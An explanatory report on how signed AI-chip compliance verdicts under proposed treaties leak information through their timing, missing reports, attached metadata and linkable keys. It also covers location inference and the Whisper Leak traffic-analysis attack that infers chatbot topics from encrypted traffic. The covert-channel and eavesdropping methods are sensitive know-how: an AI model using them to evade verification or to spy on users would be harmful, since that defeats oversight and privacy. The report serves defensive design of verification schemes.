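# Information leakage through the timing and pattern of chip compliance verdicts

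## What is a chip compliance verdict, and what does its recipient see?

A chip compliance verdict is a short signed message that states whether an AI chip has followed an agreed rule. A protected processor beside the chip examines the chip's work, compares it with the rule and reports only "compliant" or "not compliant". Researchers have proposed such verdicts so that rival states can check each other's AI development without opening their data centres to each other. However, each verdict also arrives at a particular time, after a check of a particular length, and with other data attached. Any of these may depend on work the chip's owner meant to keep private.

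### Why a treaty would limit chips, and who would check

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic behind training and running large AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual case for limiting their use, which is that advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build or could escape human control, and that dangers this large can lead even rivals to cooperate. A state that holds back alone may fall behind, so each side wants evidence about what the other is doing. Chips are a convenient source of that evidence. They are physical objects from a supply chain that a few companies dominate, whereas data and algorithms spread around the world as copies (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).

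One likely form of limit is a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as an amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible. Compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. The EU's AI Act already attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. However, regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

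Diplomacy has not yet produced a treaty limit. At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that verification could expand what the two countries can agree on.

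The prover is the state or company that runs the chips and must show that it complies. The verifier is the party that receives the verdicts. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* starts from the hardest case, in which each party is a government working with all its domestic companies and neither is honest. The prover may be secretly breaking the agreement, and the verifier may be using the inspection to steal model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), source code and training data.

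So the prover will not simply hand over its logs. A neutral inspectorate could read everything and announce only the conclusion, but in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) think it extremely difficult to find a body that all the major powers would trust with that much access. They propose using hardware instead.

### The flexHEG design

That hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, based on a concept by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. Its "guarantee processor", here called the secure element, monitors the accelerator and checks compliance with the rules. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the secure element and the accelerator. If someone breaks into it, a detection circuit wipes the secret key the secure element uses to sign its statements. The design would be open source, so each side could look for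 backdoors.

The original *flexHEGs memo* (2024) proposed local, privacy-preserving checks that would remove the need for central chip registries, geolocation or even human inspections. The later reports keep the local checks but give up some of the rest. In *Part III* of the flexHEG series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) want an international body to oversee production and keep a registry of relevant chips and data centres. This matters for leakage because a verifier that knows which chips are in which building can link what it learns from a chip's messages to a place.

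Petrie and colleagues describe the ideal output as a claim that the use of certain devices up to a certain time has always complied with a certain ruleset, with nothing else shared. Each secure element would produce "receipts" for work done, for instance that three devices contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result. Other secure elements would add these up and replace the sum with the coarser statement "less than L FLOP", so that the exact total stays inside the protected hardware. This works only if a machine can decide whether the rule was followed. A rule that models must be "safe" may have no precise technical meaning, in which case somebody has to look at the detailed receipts.

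### One verdict from start to finish

The example throughout is a data centre with 16,384 accelerators, each of which must send the verifier one verdict a day. The daily schedule is an illustrative assumption, as is the rule that no model may take more than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. If each accelerator sustains roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the whole cluster would need about 177 days to reach the limit.

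The secure element first needs information about what its accelerator is doing. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of the series, list the possible sources: memory contents, instructions sent to the chip, traffic between chips, built-in performance counters and power use. In their preferred layout, a part of the flexHEG hardware called the "interlock" sits on the path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, which makes it hard to feed the secure element false information.

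The next step is to count operations across chips, because training spreads one model over many of them. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne sketch, each interlock starts with a new session number and a counter at zero. Whenever its accelerator sends data to another, the interlock puts its log of FLOP counts in front of the data. The receiving interlock adds any sources missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for the others. The entries have to stay separate because a single running tally would count some operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but with a single tally A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. At 28 bytes per entry, a log covering all 16,384 accelerators takes up less than half a megabyte.

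The secure element then sums the log, compares the total with $10^{26}$ and signs the result with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that device and that nobody has altered it since. A signed statement of this kind from hardware is called an attestation. In the basic design, the certificate goes to the chip's owner, who may use it as proof or keep it private. Under a treaty that requires a daily verdict, withholding it would be conspicuous.

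Petrie and Aarne also suggest attaching the detailed FLOP log to data that leaves the cluster, so that someone who later combines several results can add up the operations without counting any twice. But anyone who can read the log learns how many chips took part and how much work each did. If other flexHEG devices combine the results, the secure elements can exchange the log in encrypted form, so the verifier never needs to see it.

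### What reaches the recipient

The agreed content is one word. Along with it the recipient may observe:

- the verdict itself, which in a well-behaved data centre is nearly always "compliant";
- the time of the message, which marks the end of a job if the secure element reports whenever a job ends;
- what set off the check: a clock, a request from the verifier, or an event on the chip such as the start of a new workload;
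- how long the check took, provided the recipient knows when it began, as a verifier does after sending a request;
- attestation metadata, meaning everything in the signed message apart from the verdict, for example a counter or the identity of the device;
- the absence of a message that was due.

Missing messages are an awkward case because verification depends on noticing them, and a verifier who is spying can learn from them too. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, called a heartbeat, and that somebody investigate any device that misses one. Cankaya also relies on the verifier noticing when expected messages stop.

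The flexHEG designers propose using timing to verify location. A device can show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a trusted landmark, because the response time limits how far away it can be. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that returns over fibre within one millisecond came from no more than about 100 kilometres away. Petrie and colleagues expect country-level precision in most cases and much better precision from a nearby landmark, but they note that a device could delay its answers to make the measurement less precise. A treaty can provide for this kind of location verification, but if a verifier quietly does the same thing with its requests for verdicts, it is a leak.

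### Bits, side channels and covert channels

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail verdict therefore carries at most one bit. If the message is equally likely to arrive in any of the 24 hours of the day, the hour of arrival carries $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits. Those bits reveal something about the workload if the hour follows the prover's job schedule, but not if the secure element picks the hour at random.

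A side channel is an unintended clue that reveals what a system is doing. A chip's supply current is one example. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 accelerator and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). A statistical model fitted only to data from idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows of training as different. The experiment was meant to help verifiers, and it measured current at the chip rather than messages sent from it. If a prover had agreed to disclose only a pass or a fail, the same current would also reveal when training was under way.

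A covert channel is a hidden route by which a component deliberately sends out information. For example, a secure element with malicious firmware could send its verdict immediately to signal a 0 and ten milliseconds late to signal a 1. Both verdicts would read "compliant" and carry valid signatures. Cankaya describes a cruder method for a system that sends a result only if devices from both sides agree. The verifier's device deliberately gives a wrong answer, so nothing is sent, and the missing message conveys one bit. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a limit for faults and investigate if it is exceeded.

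Not all papers use these terms the same way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) counts deliberate changes to the timing of signals as a side channel and uses "steganography" for messages hidden in places such as the filler bytes of network packets. Under the definitions above, both are covert channels.

### What the prover stands to lose

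Model weights are too large to leak this way. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each holds $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. If every accelerator in the example leaked one bit a day, the transfer would take more than a million years. The secrets at risk are small facts, such as the date a training run began, which is about 8.5 bits if every day of the year is equally likely.

A verifier can also combine small facts to estimate how much computation a training run used. Suppose the prover trains a model on the whole cluster for 90 days, using about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, half the limit. The verifier receives nearly 1.5 million verdicts, all "compliant", and the aggregation inside the secure elements is meant to hide the exact total. If the verifier can work out from the pattern of messages when the run started, when it stopped and how many chips took part, it can multiply the run's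 length by the number of chips and a typical chip speed to get a fair estimate of the total. A rival with this information would learn how big the next model is, and perhaps when to expect it. Clues about how the work is divided among chips could also narrow down the model's design, which companies guard as a trade secret.

The sensitive facts are different for armed forces. Petrie and colleagues envisage militaries training models in flexHEG-equipped data centres and making verifiable claims about them. Messages from such a site might reveal its location, or show that its computers had suddenly become busy, which a rival could read as preparation for an operation. Even a single bit may be very useful to a rival if it arrives at the right moment.

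### Three observers

What an observer can learn depends heavily on who the observer is. The remote verifier, which is the intended recipient, can read each message in full, see when it arrived and notice gaps, and it may be able to request further checks. It also keeps the records for years and can re-examine them. Because it is remote, it cannot put a probe on the power supply.

An inspector in the data centre may be able to time a check from its start, pick up electrical or acoustic signals, or see which racks are running. Cankaya relies on physical monitoring to stop the prover from cheating, and so has to limit what that monitoring reveals. Sensors would send the verifier only an alarm, and inspection teams would include people of diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

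An outsider on the network, perhaps the intelligence service of a third state with access to a cable along the route, can also observe the messages. Encryption hides the verdict and the metadata inside it, but not the number, size and timing of the messages. Drawing conclusions from these is called traffic analysis. Treaty clauses on the proper use of verdicts do not bind the outsider, because it has not signed the treaty. Encryption also does not protect against the remote verifier, which holds the keys.

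### What exists and what is still on paper

Several building blocks for compliance verdicts are in commercial use. Chips can block startup if their firmware is unauthorised, and they can attest to the software they are running. Confidential computing, which shields data from the machine's operator during processing, is an industry standard. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation.

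The full flexHEG is a proposal. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, which covers only the observation step of the chain. They think deployment could take two to four years if the parts are straightforward to fit to existing hardware. They estimate that versions built into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Ansari classifies on-chip compute metering, which includes flexHEG, as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototypes.

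Most of the 2026 prototypes use a different approach. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the engineering firm's pilot, which attaches network taps to a rack of H200 accelerators and recomputes samples of their work. It also describes a test site with H100 servers run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the mechanisms and publishes the results, including the failures. Both accounts come from people building the systems. Cankaya and colleagues specify a gateway that would carry all of a data centre's outside traffic, but it is only a design, with a cost estimate for a demonstration device.

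Cankaya would go further and drop the search for a chip that two rival states both trust, on the grounds that there is no accepted method of proving that an electronic system contains no vulnerabilities. The verifier would instead receive hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that do not reveal the data itself, and later the results of spot checks on random samples. The timing of those results can still leak information, so Cankaya proposes re-sending them in batches or at random times. Abandoning flexHEG would therefore not remove the leakage problem. Because no flexHEG verdict stream is in operation, nobody can measure its leakage directly, and most of the evidence about the size of the problem has to come from analogies with security chips, encrypted internet traffic and nuclear arms control.

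## What do the timing and frequency of reports reveal?

How much a report's timing reveals depends mostly on what triggers the chip to send it. If the chip sends a report whenever a new job starts, anyone who sees the message go out knows when the job began, even if the message is fully encrypted. A report triggered by a clock reveals very little by its arrival, because the chip would have sent it anyway.

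### Four triggers

Some designs tie messages to jobs. Petrie and Aarne describe a version of the flexHEG procedure for linking chips into a cluster in which each secure element requests permission from an outside governance system before it sends data to other chips. The request goes out just before a job starts, so its timing reveals when the job starts.

Licensing schemes also produce messages, because a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid signed licence and has to request a new one when the old one runs out. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose making the chip answer a fresh cryptographic challenge each time, so that the prover cannot stockpile licences by asking early. They add that a late request could trigger a physical inspection. Under other schemes, the verifier can send a request whenever it likes, or the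 two sides can agree on a timetable, as in the running example of one verdict per chip per day.

In this invented example, a chip starts training on Monday at 09:00. On Wednesday technicians switch the server off from 14:00 to 16:00 to replace a part, and training resumes until Friday at 18:00. The chip is idle over the weekend and starts a new job the following Monday at 09:00. An outsider on the network can see messages but cannot read them. The table assumes that a licence covers 24 hours of computing and that the chip begins the week with a full licence.

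| Trigger | Messages the outsider sees | What the outsider can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Job start | Mon 09:00, Wed 16:00, next Mon 09:00 | When each job started or restarted |
| Licence renewal | Tue 09:00, Wed 09:00, Thu 11:00, Fri 11:00, next Tue 02:00 | That the chip stood idle for 2 hours between Wednesday and Thursday, and for 63 hours between Friday and the next Tuesday |
| Verifier request | Tue 10:00 (request and reply), Wed 15:00 (request only) | When the verifier was curious, and that the chip was out of reach on Wednesday afternoon |
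| Fixed clock | Every midnight | That the chip was switched on at midnight |

The chip renews its licence after every 24 hours of use. An outsider who knows the terms of the licence, which a treaty might well make public, can subtract 24 hours from the gap between two renewals to find out how long the chip was idle, though not exactly when. A licence that lasted 24 hours by the calendar would leak much less, because the chip would renew it daily whether it was busy or not.

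Designers can also avoid some messages altogether. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each secure element could look up the other chips' public keys in a table stored on the device, so that no request leaves the data centre for an observer to time. The drawback is that the governance system is no longer notified of a cluster before the cluster starts work. Petrie and Aarne think this notice could provide a useful level of transparency between states.

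The verifier's requests also reveal information about the verifier itself. If it usually checks a site once a week and then checks it six times in one day, an outsider can guess that something has made it suspicious.

None of these messages shows what kind of job the chip was running. A start time is much more informative when thousands of chips report the same one.

### When a report fails to arrive

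Because nearly every scheduled report arrives, the verifier learns almost nothing new from receiving one but a lot when one is missing. The "all OK" signal in the flexHEG design relies on this. A break-in wipes the secure element's keys, so the chip can no longer sign an "all OK", and the missing signal serves as the alarm. Without that alarm, people might go on using a compromised accelerator.

Harack and colleagues describe a faster version, the liveness ping. The verifier sends a cryptographic challenge, perhaps every few seconds, that only a device with the original secret key can answer. A prover who wanted to modify the hardware would have to finish between two pings. The ping fails if the prover has copied the key, so Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides monitor the supply chain and that inspectors watch the installation.

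Harack and colleagues warn that lost contact is not reliable evidence of tampering, because AI chips often need maintenance or fail. They want to supplement the pings with other information, such as networking and electric power data. This would help distinguish a failed chip from one that somebody has opened, but it would also give a spying verifier more to work with. The prover's explanations can leak information too. To show that a two-hour silence was innocent, the prover may have to disclose what broke, and a few years of such disclosures would reveal how reliable its hardware is and how quickly it can find spare parts.

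The interval between reports determines both how long a cheat has to tamper with the chip and how precisely a spy can time events. In the invented week, the midnight reports missed Wednesday's repair completely, which suits a prover who wants privacy, but they would also have missed two hours of tampering. A ping every five seconds, or 17,280 replies a day, would leave almost no time to tamper, but it would record the start and end of the repair to within about five seconds.

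A third state that controls part of the route could also block the messages on purpose. The verifier would see the same silence as if the prover had broken into its own chips.

### Finding a chip from its replies

Governments have ordinary reasons for wanting to know where chips are. Regulators could use location data to find stolen or missing chips, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip owners could also use it to prove that they have not diverted their chips to buyers under export controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses two ways to track chips for a treaty, remote location checks and physical inspection.

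No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be. A reply to one server places the chip inside a circle, and replies to servers in several cities place it where the circles overlap. Congestion can make the chip seem further away than it is but never nearer, so the fastest of many replies gives the tightest limit. A verifier that pings a chip every few seconds to check for tampering therefore also collects thousands of distance measurements a day, whether or not the treaty provides for location checks.

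Revealing where chips are may hardly matter for a commercial data centre, since a building full of AI chips is difficult to hide. It matters much more for armed forces, because an enemy that knows where military hardware is can attack it. Harack and colleagues think precise location checks would create a severe conflict between transparency and security for militaries, and that less precise checks might ease it.

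They also sketch a way to verify military chips without knowing their location, by putting a small data centre in a standard shipping container. Both sides would check the hardware in a shared facility and switch on the verification data streams. The prover could then move the container anywhere. Shipping containers are common, look alike and need no rare infrastructure that might reveal where they are. All messages would pass through the prover's network, which could disguise their origin. If a container lost contact for more than an agreed number of seconds, the treaty could require the prover to bring it in for reinspection.

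If the relay in the prover's network added the same delay to every reply, the verifier could estimate that delay and subtract it. It would be safer for the relay to release each reply at a fixed time after the request arrived, however far away the container is. Light in fibre takes about 200 milliseconds to reach the far side of the world and return, so with a somewhat longer fixed time, the verifier could locate the relay but nothing beyond it. This wait would fit easily between pings sent every few seconds.

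Sensor data are harder to disguise. The container would carry sensors to show that nobody had opened it, and any timestamped reading can help locate the sensor that took it. Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier that sets off a "loud" event, such as an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake, and notes exactly when the spike appears in the readings. A few such events in different places would be enough to find the container.

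Their suggested remedies are:

- shielding against sound and electromagnetic signals;
- sensors with lower accuracy and coarser timing;
- ways of blurring the exact time of events inside the container;
- processing the readings only in privacy-preserving software whose code the prover has examined.

They do not expect any of these to be perfect, and they call the whole container proposal highly speculative. Coarser timing would help much more against a pulse than against an earthquake. A pulse travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so a reading timed to the nearest second gives no useful information about distance. Seismic waves travel only roughly six kilometres in that time, so the same reading would still narrow the distance to within a few kilometres.

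A stream of bare verdicts contains no sensor readings, but it could still record a loud event if the shock tripped a tamper alarm or interrupted the heartbeat. The verifier might not have to cause the event itself. If a container falls silent at 14:03, just when a certain town lost power, that is a strong clue to the container's location. Repairs could also reveal the location, because faulty hardware would either stay faulty or go back to the shared facility, and a rival could try to follow the container when it leaves.

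### Certificate checks on the web

Web browsers have long made a check that resembles a compliance verdict. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file signed by a certificate authority. The authority can revoke the certificate, for instance after someone steals the website's secret key. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser ask the authority about one certificate, and the answer is little more than "good" or "revoked".

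Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service in August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. When a browser uses OCSP to check a website's certificate, the authority immediately learns that someone at a particular internet address is visiting that website. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but Aas noted that an authority might retain it by accident or be legally required to collect it. The service was also a burden to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak in 2025.

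Let's Encrypt now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. Software can check any website against a list without telling the authority which website it is checking. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* describes another fix, "stapling", in which the website sends the browser a copy of the authority's answer so that the browser does not have to ask.

Both fixes have counterparts in the chip designs. The table of public keys stored on each flexHEG device resembles a revocation list, because the device has the information before it needs it. Stapling is closer to the basic flexHEG arrangement, in which the prover receives the certificate and passes it on when it needs to prove something.

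The comparison fits best where a chip must request authorization before each job. Like the certificate authority, the governance system would then accumulate a log of the prover's work, even if nobody intended it to. The comparison is weaker for a daily verdict, since a message sent every midnight does not depend on what the chip is doing. An OCSP request also identifies the certificate being checked, so its contents leak information as well as its timing. Aas described a risk and did not report any actual abuse of the records.

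### Encrypted chatbot traffic

Researchers have measured how much an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted chatbot traffic. A chatbot produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually sends the tokens to the user as it goes. Standard web encryption hides the text but adds only a constant amount to the length of each message, so an eavesdropper can tell roughly how long each piece of the answer is, and can also see when it was sent. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an early attack by Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%.

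In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it with the help of a language model. They put each version to a chatbot 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and repeated this for 28 models. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages, holding back 20 of the 100 versions to test whether the classifiers could recognise new wordings.

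McDonald and Bar Or scored the attack with a measure that rewards finding the target conversations without raising false alarms. A perfect attack scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. They also projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the target conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. Microsoft's blog post on the study, *Whisper Leak* (2025), cautions that these projections depend on limited test data and that real traffic might differ.

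Most of this success came from message sizes. Timing alone scored about 70% on average. For Mistral Large, one of the most exposed models, size alone scored 100% and timing alone only 64%. It is easy to make every chip verdict the same length, so the weaker timing results are the relevant comparison.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying the providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed defences by October, while other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft also adopted, adds random text of varying length to each message. In a test on a Microsoft-hosted model, it lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, which Microsoft considers enough that the attack is no longer a practical risk. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack outside the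 laboratory.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues tried to infer more kinds of information. They recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models on their own server, using 60 prompts in six categories. A classifier using all the traffic features identified the model 97.7% of the time. In a separate comparison of features, timing alone identified it 66.5% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Response timing also identified the prompt's category 55.4% of the time, against about 17% for guessing. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes 3.32 bits, and Pouryousef and colleagues estimated that the gaps between messages supplied 1.68 of them.

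The researchers also recorded teams of AI agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. Even after removing every feature based on size, they could identify which of ten types of task a team was doing in 54% to 59% of cases, depending on how the team was organised. This experiment is somewhat closer to chip verdicts than a single chat is, because it relied on when the agents were active, when they paused and how the task progressed.

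The conditions favoured the attacker, though. Pouryousef and colleagues captured the traffic close to its source, before the wider internet could disturb its timing. Their classifier also had a complete list of possible answers to choose from, with labelled examples of each. *Detecting Shadow AI* mentions similar practical obstacles to this kind of surveillance, including the need to capture traffic along its route and to train separately on each agent and provider.

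How much of this would apply to chips depends on the reporting scheme. A chatbot can send hundreds of messages within a few seconds to deliver one answer, and the work of producing each token affects when its message is sent. A daily verdict at a fixed hour provides no comparable timing data. Liveness pings come closer because they yield thousands of response times a day. Those times might vary with the accelerator's workload if the secure element shares a network link, memory or power supply with it, but nobody has measured this on a flexHEG device.

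An attacker would also need training examples. Anyone can collect them from a chatbot by asking it questions and recording the traffic, but a verifier cannot run test jobs on the prover's chips. Under a treaty that binds both sides, though, the verifier would have similar chips with similar secure elements of its own. It could record its own reports during training, inference and idle periods, and train a classifier on them. The classifier would probably do worse on the prover's data centre, where the hardware and schedules differ. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained on teams organised in one way and tested on teams organised in another, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, which was still about five times better than guessing.

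## What does the data attached to a verdict reveal?

Along with the verdict "compliant", a verifier needs evidence that a genuine chip running approved software sent the message and that the prover is not replaying an old verdict. The signed message includes this evidence, some of which can reveal events that a fixed reporting time would otherwise hide. Existing attestation formats show what engineers usually attach.

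### The clock and counters in a TPM quote

Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and signs statements about the machine. The industry's current specification, the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, dates from March 2026. A TPM reports on its machine by signing a "quote", which contains:

- a digest, or short fingerprint, of the software that the machine loaded as it started;
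- extra data from whoever asked for the quote, usually a random number;
- the TPM's firmware version;
- a clock that counts milliseconds while the TPM has power;
- a reset counter, which normally rises when the machine reboots;
- a restart counter, which normally rises when the machine wakes from suspension;
- a flag that shows whether the clock may have gone backwards.

A verifier wants the clock and counters because somebody may have tampered with a machine while it was off. In the invented week described earlier, the daily midnight reports missed the two hours on Wednesday when technicians had the server switched off for repairs. A quote attached to each report would reveal the gap, because between the midnights before and after the repairs the clock would advance by only 22 hours, or 79.2 million milliseconds, and the reset counter would rise by one. The verifier would still not know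 what time of day the repairs took place.

The reset counter reveals more if the operator reboots servers between jobs. If it stays constant for 90 days and then rises, a long training run may have just ended, although on a single machine a repair or software update would look the same. Resets can also accompany a change of use. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) note that an H100 accelerator enters confidential-computing mode only after its next reset. A counter of accelerator resets could therefore show when an operator switched between confidential and ordinary work.

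A verifier can use the firmware version to check whether a TPM has a known flaw, and a spy can use it to find machines to attack. Leaving the version out of the message may not hide it. *EK Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* describes newer TPMs whose keys depend on the firmware. When the firmware changes, the TPM switches to a new key, and its bootloader (the code that starts the firmware) certifies that key. The certificate is then evidence of the firmware version, whether or not the message includes it.

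### The fields in an Entity Attestation Token

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a general internet standard for attestation messages from devices such as phones and network equipment. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a set of optional fields, so treaty designers could pick only those they need.

| Field | Why a verifier wants it | What it could expose |
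|---|---|---|
| Permanent device ID | To count chips and recognise duplicates | One chip's history over its whole life |
| Uptime in seconds | To notice a recent reboot | When the machine last started |
| Boot count | To notice every reboot between two reports | How often the operator restarts machines |
| Boot seed, a value that changes at each start | To separate reports from before and after a reboot | Which reports came from the same machine, until it reboots |
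| Location | To confirm that a chip is at its declared site | The position of a military site, or a move |
| Software name and version | To rule out unapproved or vulnerable software | Update schedules and unpatched flaws |
| Debug status | To rule out tools that can inspect or alter memory | That engineers may be investigating a fault |

A location field has to give a latitude and longitude. If a treaty required only the country, its designers would have to round the coordinates or define a new field.

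Lundblade and colleagues warn that the boot seed effectively identifies a device until its next reboot, which makes it unsuitable for privacy-preserving schemes. Uptime has nearly the same effect, though they give no such warning about it. Subtracting the uptime from the time of the report gives the machine's start time, which stays the same in every report until the next reboot.

Suppose the 16,384 accelerators in the running example sit in 2,048 servers, eight to a server. Picking out one server takes 11 bits. If the servers started at random moments over the past 30 days, there are about 2.6 million possible start times, or roughly 21 bits. The start time is therefore enough to tell nearly all the servers apart without a device ID.

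Designers might also want to attach measurements of the chip's work to the verdict. H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, link traffic, memory accesses and power use, which Ansari says governance systems could adapt. Ansari also reports that classifiers using similar measurements have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to disguise their work. The secure element may need these measurements to reach its verdict, but the verifier doesn't need to see them.

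### What NVIDIA accelerators already report

NVIDIA's recent data-centre accelerators already support a check that returns a single "true" or "false". "True" means that the device is genuine and its firmware and configuration match what NVIDIA expects. The result does not show whether a training run stayed below a limit.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the other fields in the token that records this result. They include the device's ID, its hardware model, the versions of its driver and startup firmware, its debug status and whether secure boot is on. Many more fields record checks on certificates and software. The list does not include uptime, boot count or location. An optional field identifies the physical connections between accelerators and the switches that link them, which could help an observer work out how a server is wired.

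Intel's attestation service can check NVIDIA accelerators. A sample token published by Intel (2026) shows one overall "true" beside separate ID numbers for two accelerators. One request can cover up to eight accelerators on the same system, so a token that lists several IDs reveals which chips share a system.

Intel's service normally forwards the accelerator's evidence to an online NVIDIA service for checking. A local version still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and for certificate status through OCSP, the protocol that Let's Encrypt abandoned for privacy reasons. A prover that used either version unmodified could reveal to an American company when it was checking its chips.

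The data can also reveal repairs. If a memory channel fails on an H100-generation accelerator, a repair can permanently disable the channel, which changes the measurements the device reports. An NVIDIA security advisory warns that older drivers do not recognise the change and that attestation then fails. Under a treaty, the prover would then have to explain the repair, just as it would have to explain a missed heartbeat.

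### Following one chip for years

Linkability means an observer can tell that two messages came from the same device. Removing the device ID does not prevent this if the chip always signs with the same key, because the matching public key identifies the chip. Gu and colleagues describe a unique, unchangeable key that NVIDIA burns into each H100 during manufacture.

A verifier that stored signed verdicts for years could follow each chip from installation to retirement and see which chips moved together. If 2,048 chips stopped reporting from one site and reappeared five days later at another with newer drivers, the prover had probably moved them to build or enlarge a cluster there.

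A guide by the open-source project tpm2-software (2020) describes two ways to break the link. A TPM can sign with a different key for each verifier or a new key for each quote. In the second case, a trusted "privacy CA" learns the device's real identity and vouches for the new key without revealing that identity.

Using a separate key for each verifier stops two verifiers from comparing their records, but a treaty verifier would still recognise each chip by its unchanging key. A new key for every verdict would prevent this, but the privacy CA would know which chip each key belonged to, so rival states would again have to find an organisation they both trust. The guide also points out that a constant network address can defeat anonymity. The prover could avoid this by sending all its chips' messages through one relay.

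### Disguised counters and coarser fields

TPMs partly defend against linking by counters. Before a TPM signs a quote, it adds secret offsets to the reset counter, the restart counter and the firmware version. It derives these offsets from an internal secret and the name of the signing key. It does not add them when the signing key is in the platform or endorsement hierarchy, two groups of keys which the machine's manufacturer and its privacy administrator control.

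If the true reset count is 41 and the offset is 7,300,000, the verifier sees 7,300,041. Another verifier that receives quotes signed with a different key sees an unrelated number. But a key's offset does not change, so after the next reboot the first verifier sees 7,300,042 and knows that the machine has rebooted once. The defence therefore hides the total number of reboots but still reveals each new one, which might mark the end of a job. It also does not alter the clock, so two verifiers could still recognise a TPM by comparing clock readings.

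Coarser fields can reveal less. The secure element could report "no more than three reboots this month" instead of a count, or "approved software" instead of a version number. Checking software also does not require a chip's identity. For example, the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for its switches and some other server parts leave out device-specific measurements. But a secure element with compromised firmware could falsely report that its firmware was approved. A bootloader's certificate for the firmware is more convincing, but it reveals the version unless another trusted component checks it first.

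Rounding can also fail if reports are frequent. If a machine reports its uptime in whole days every five seconds, the verifier can see when the number changes from 11 to 12, which reveals the time of day the machine started to within five seconds. Reporting the calendar date of the last start avoids this, because the date doesn't depend on the hour.

### Proving that a verdict is new

Lundblade and colleagues require every use of an EAT to include proof of freshness. Without it, a prover could record a "compliant" verdict and send it again after breaking the rule. RFC 9334, which sets out the general architecture for attestation, describes three methods of proving freshness.

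A nonce is a random number that the verifier sends and the chip includes in its signed reply. It shows that the reply is newer than the request, so the chip doesn't need an accurate clock. However, the verifier chooses when to ask, and by sending each chip a different number it can tell which chip sent each reply, even if the signatures are anonymous. A nonce in an Entity Attestation Token (EAT) must contain at least 64 bits of randomness, far more than a verifier would need to label every chip in the world.

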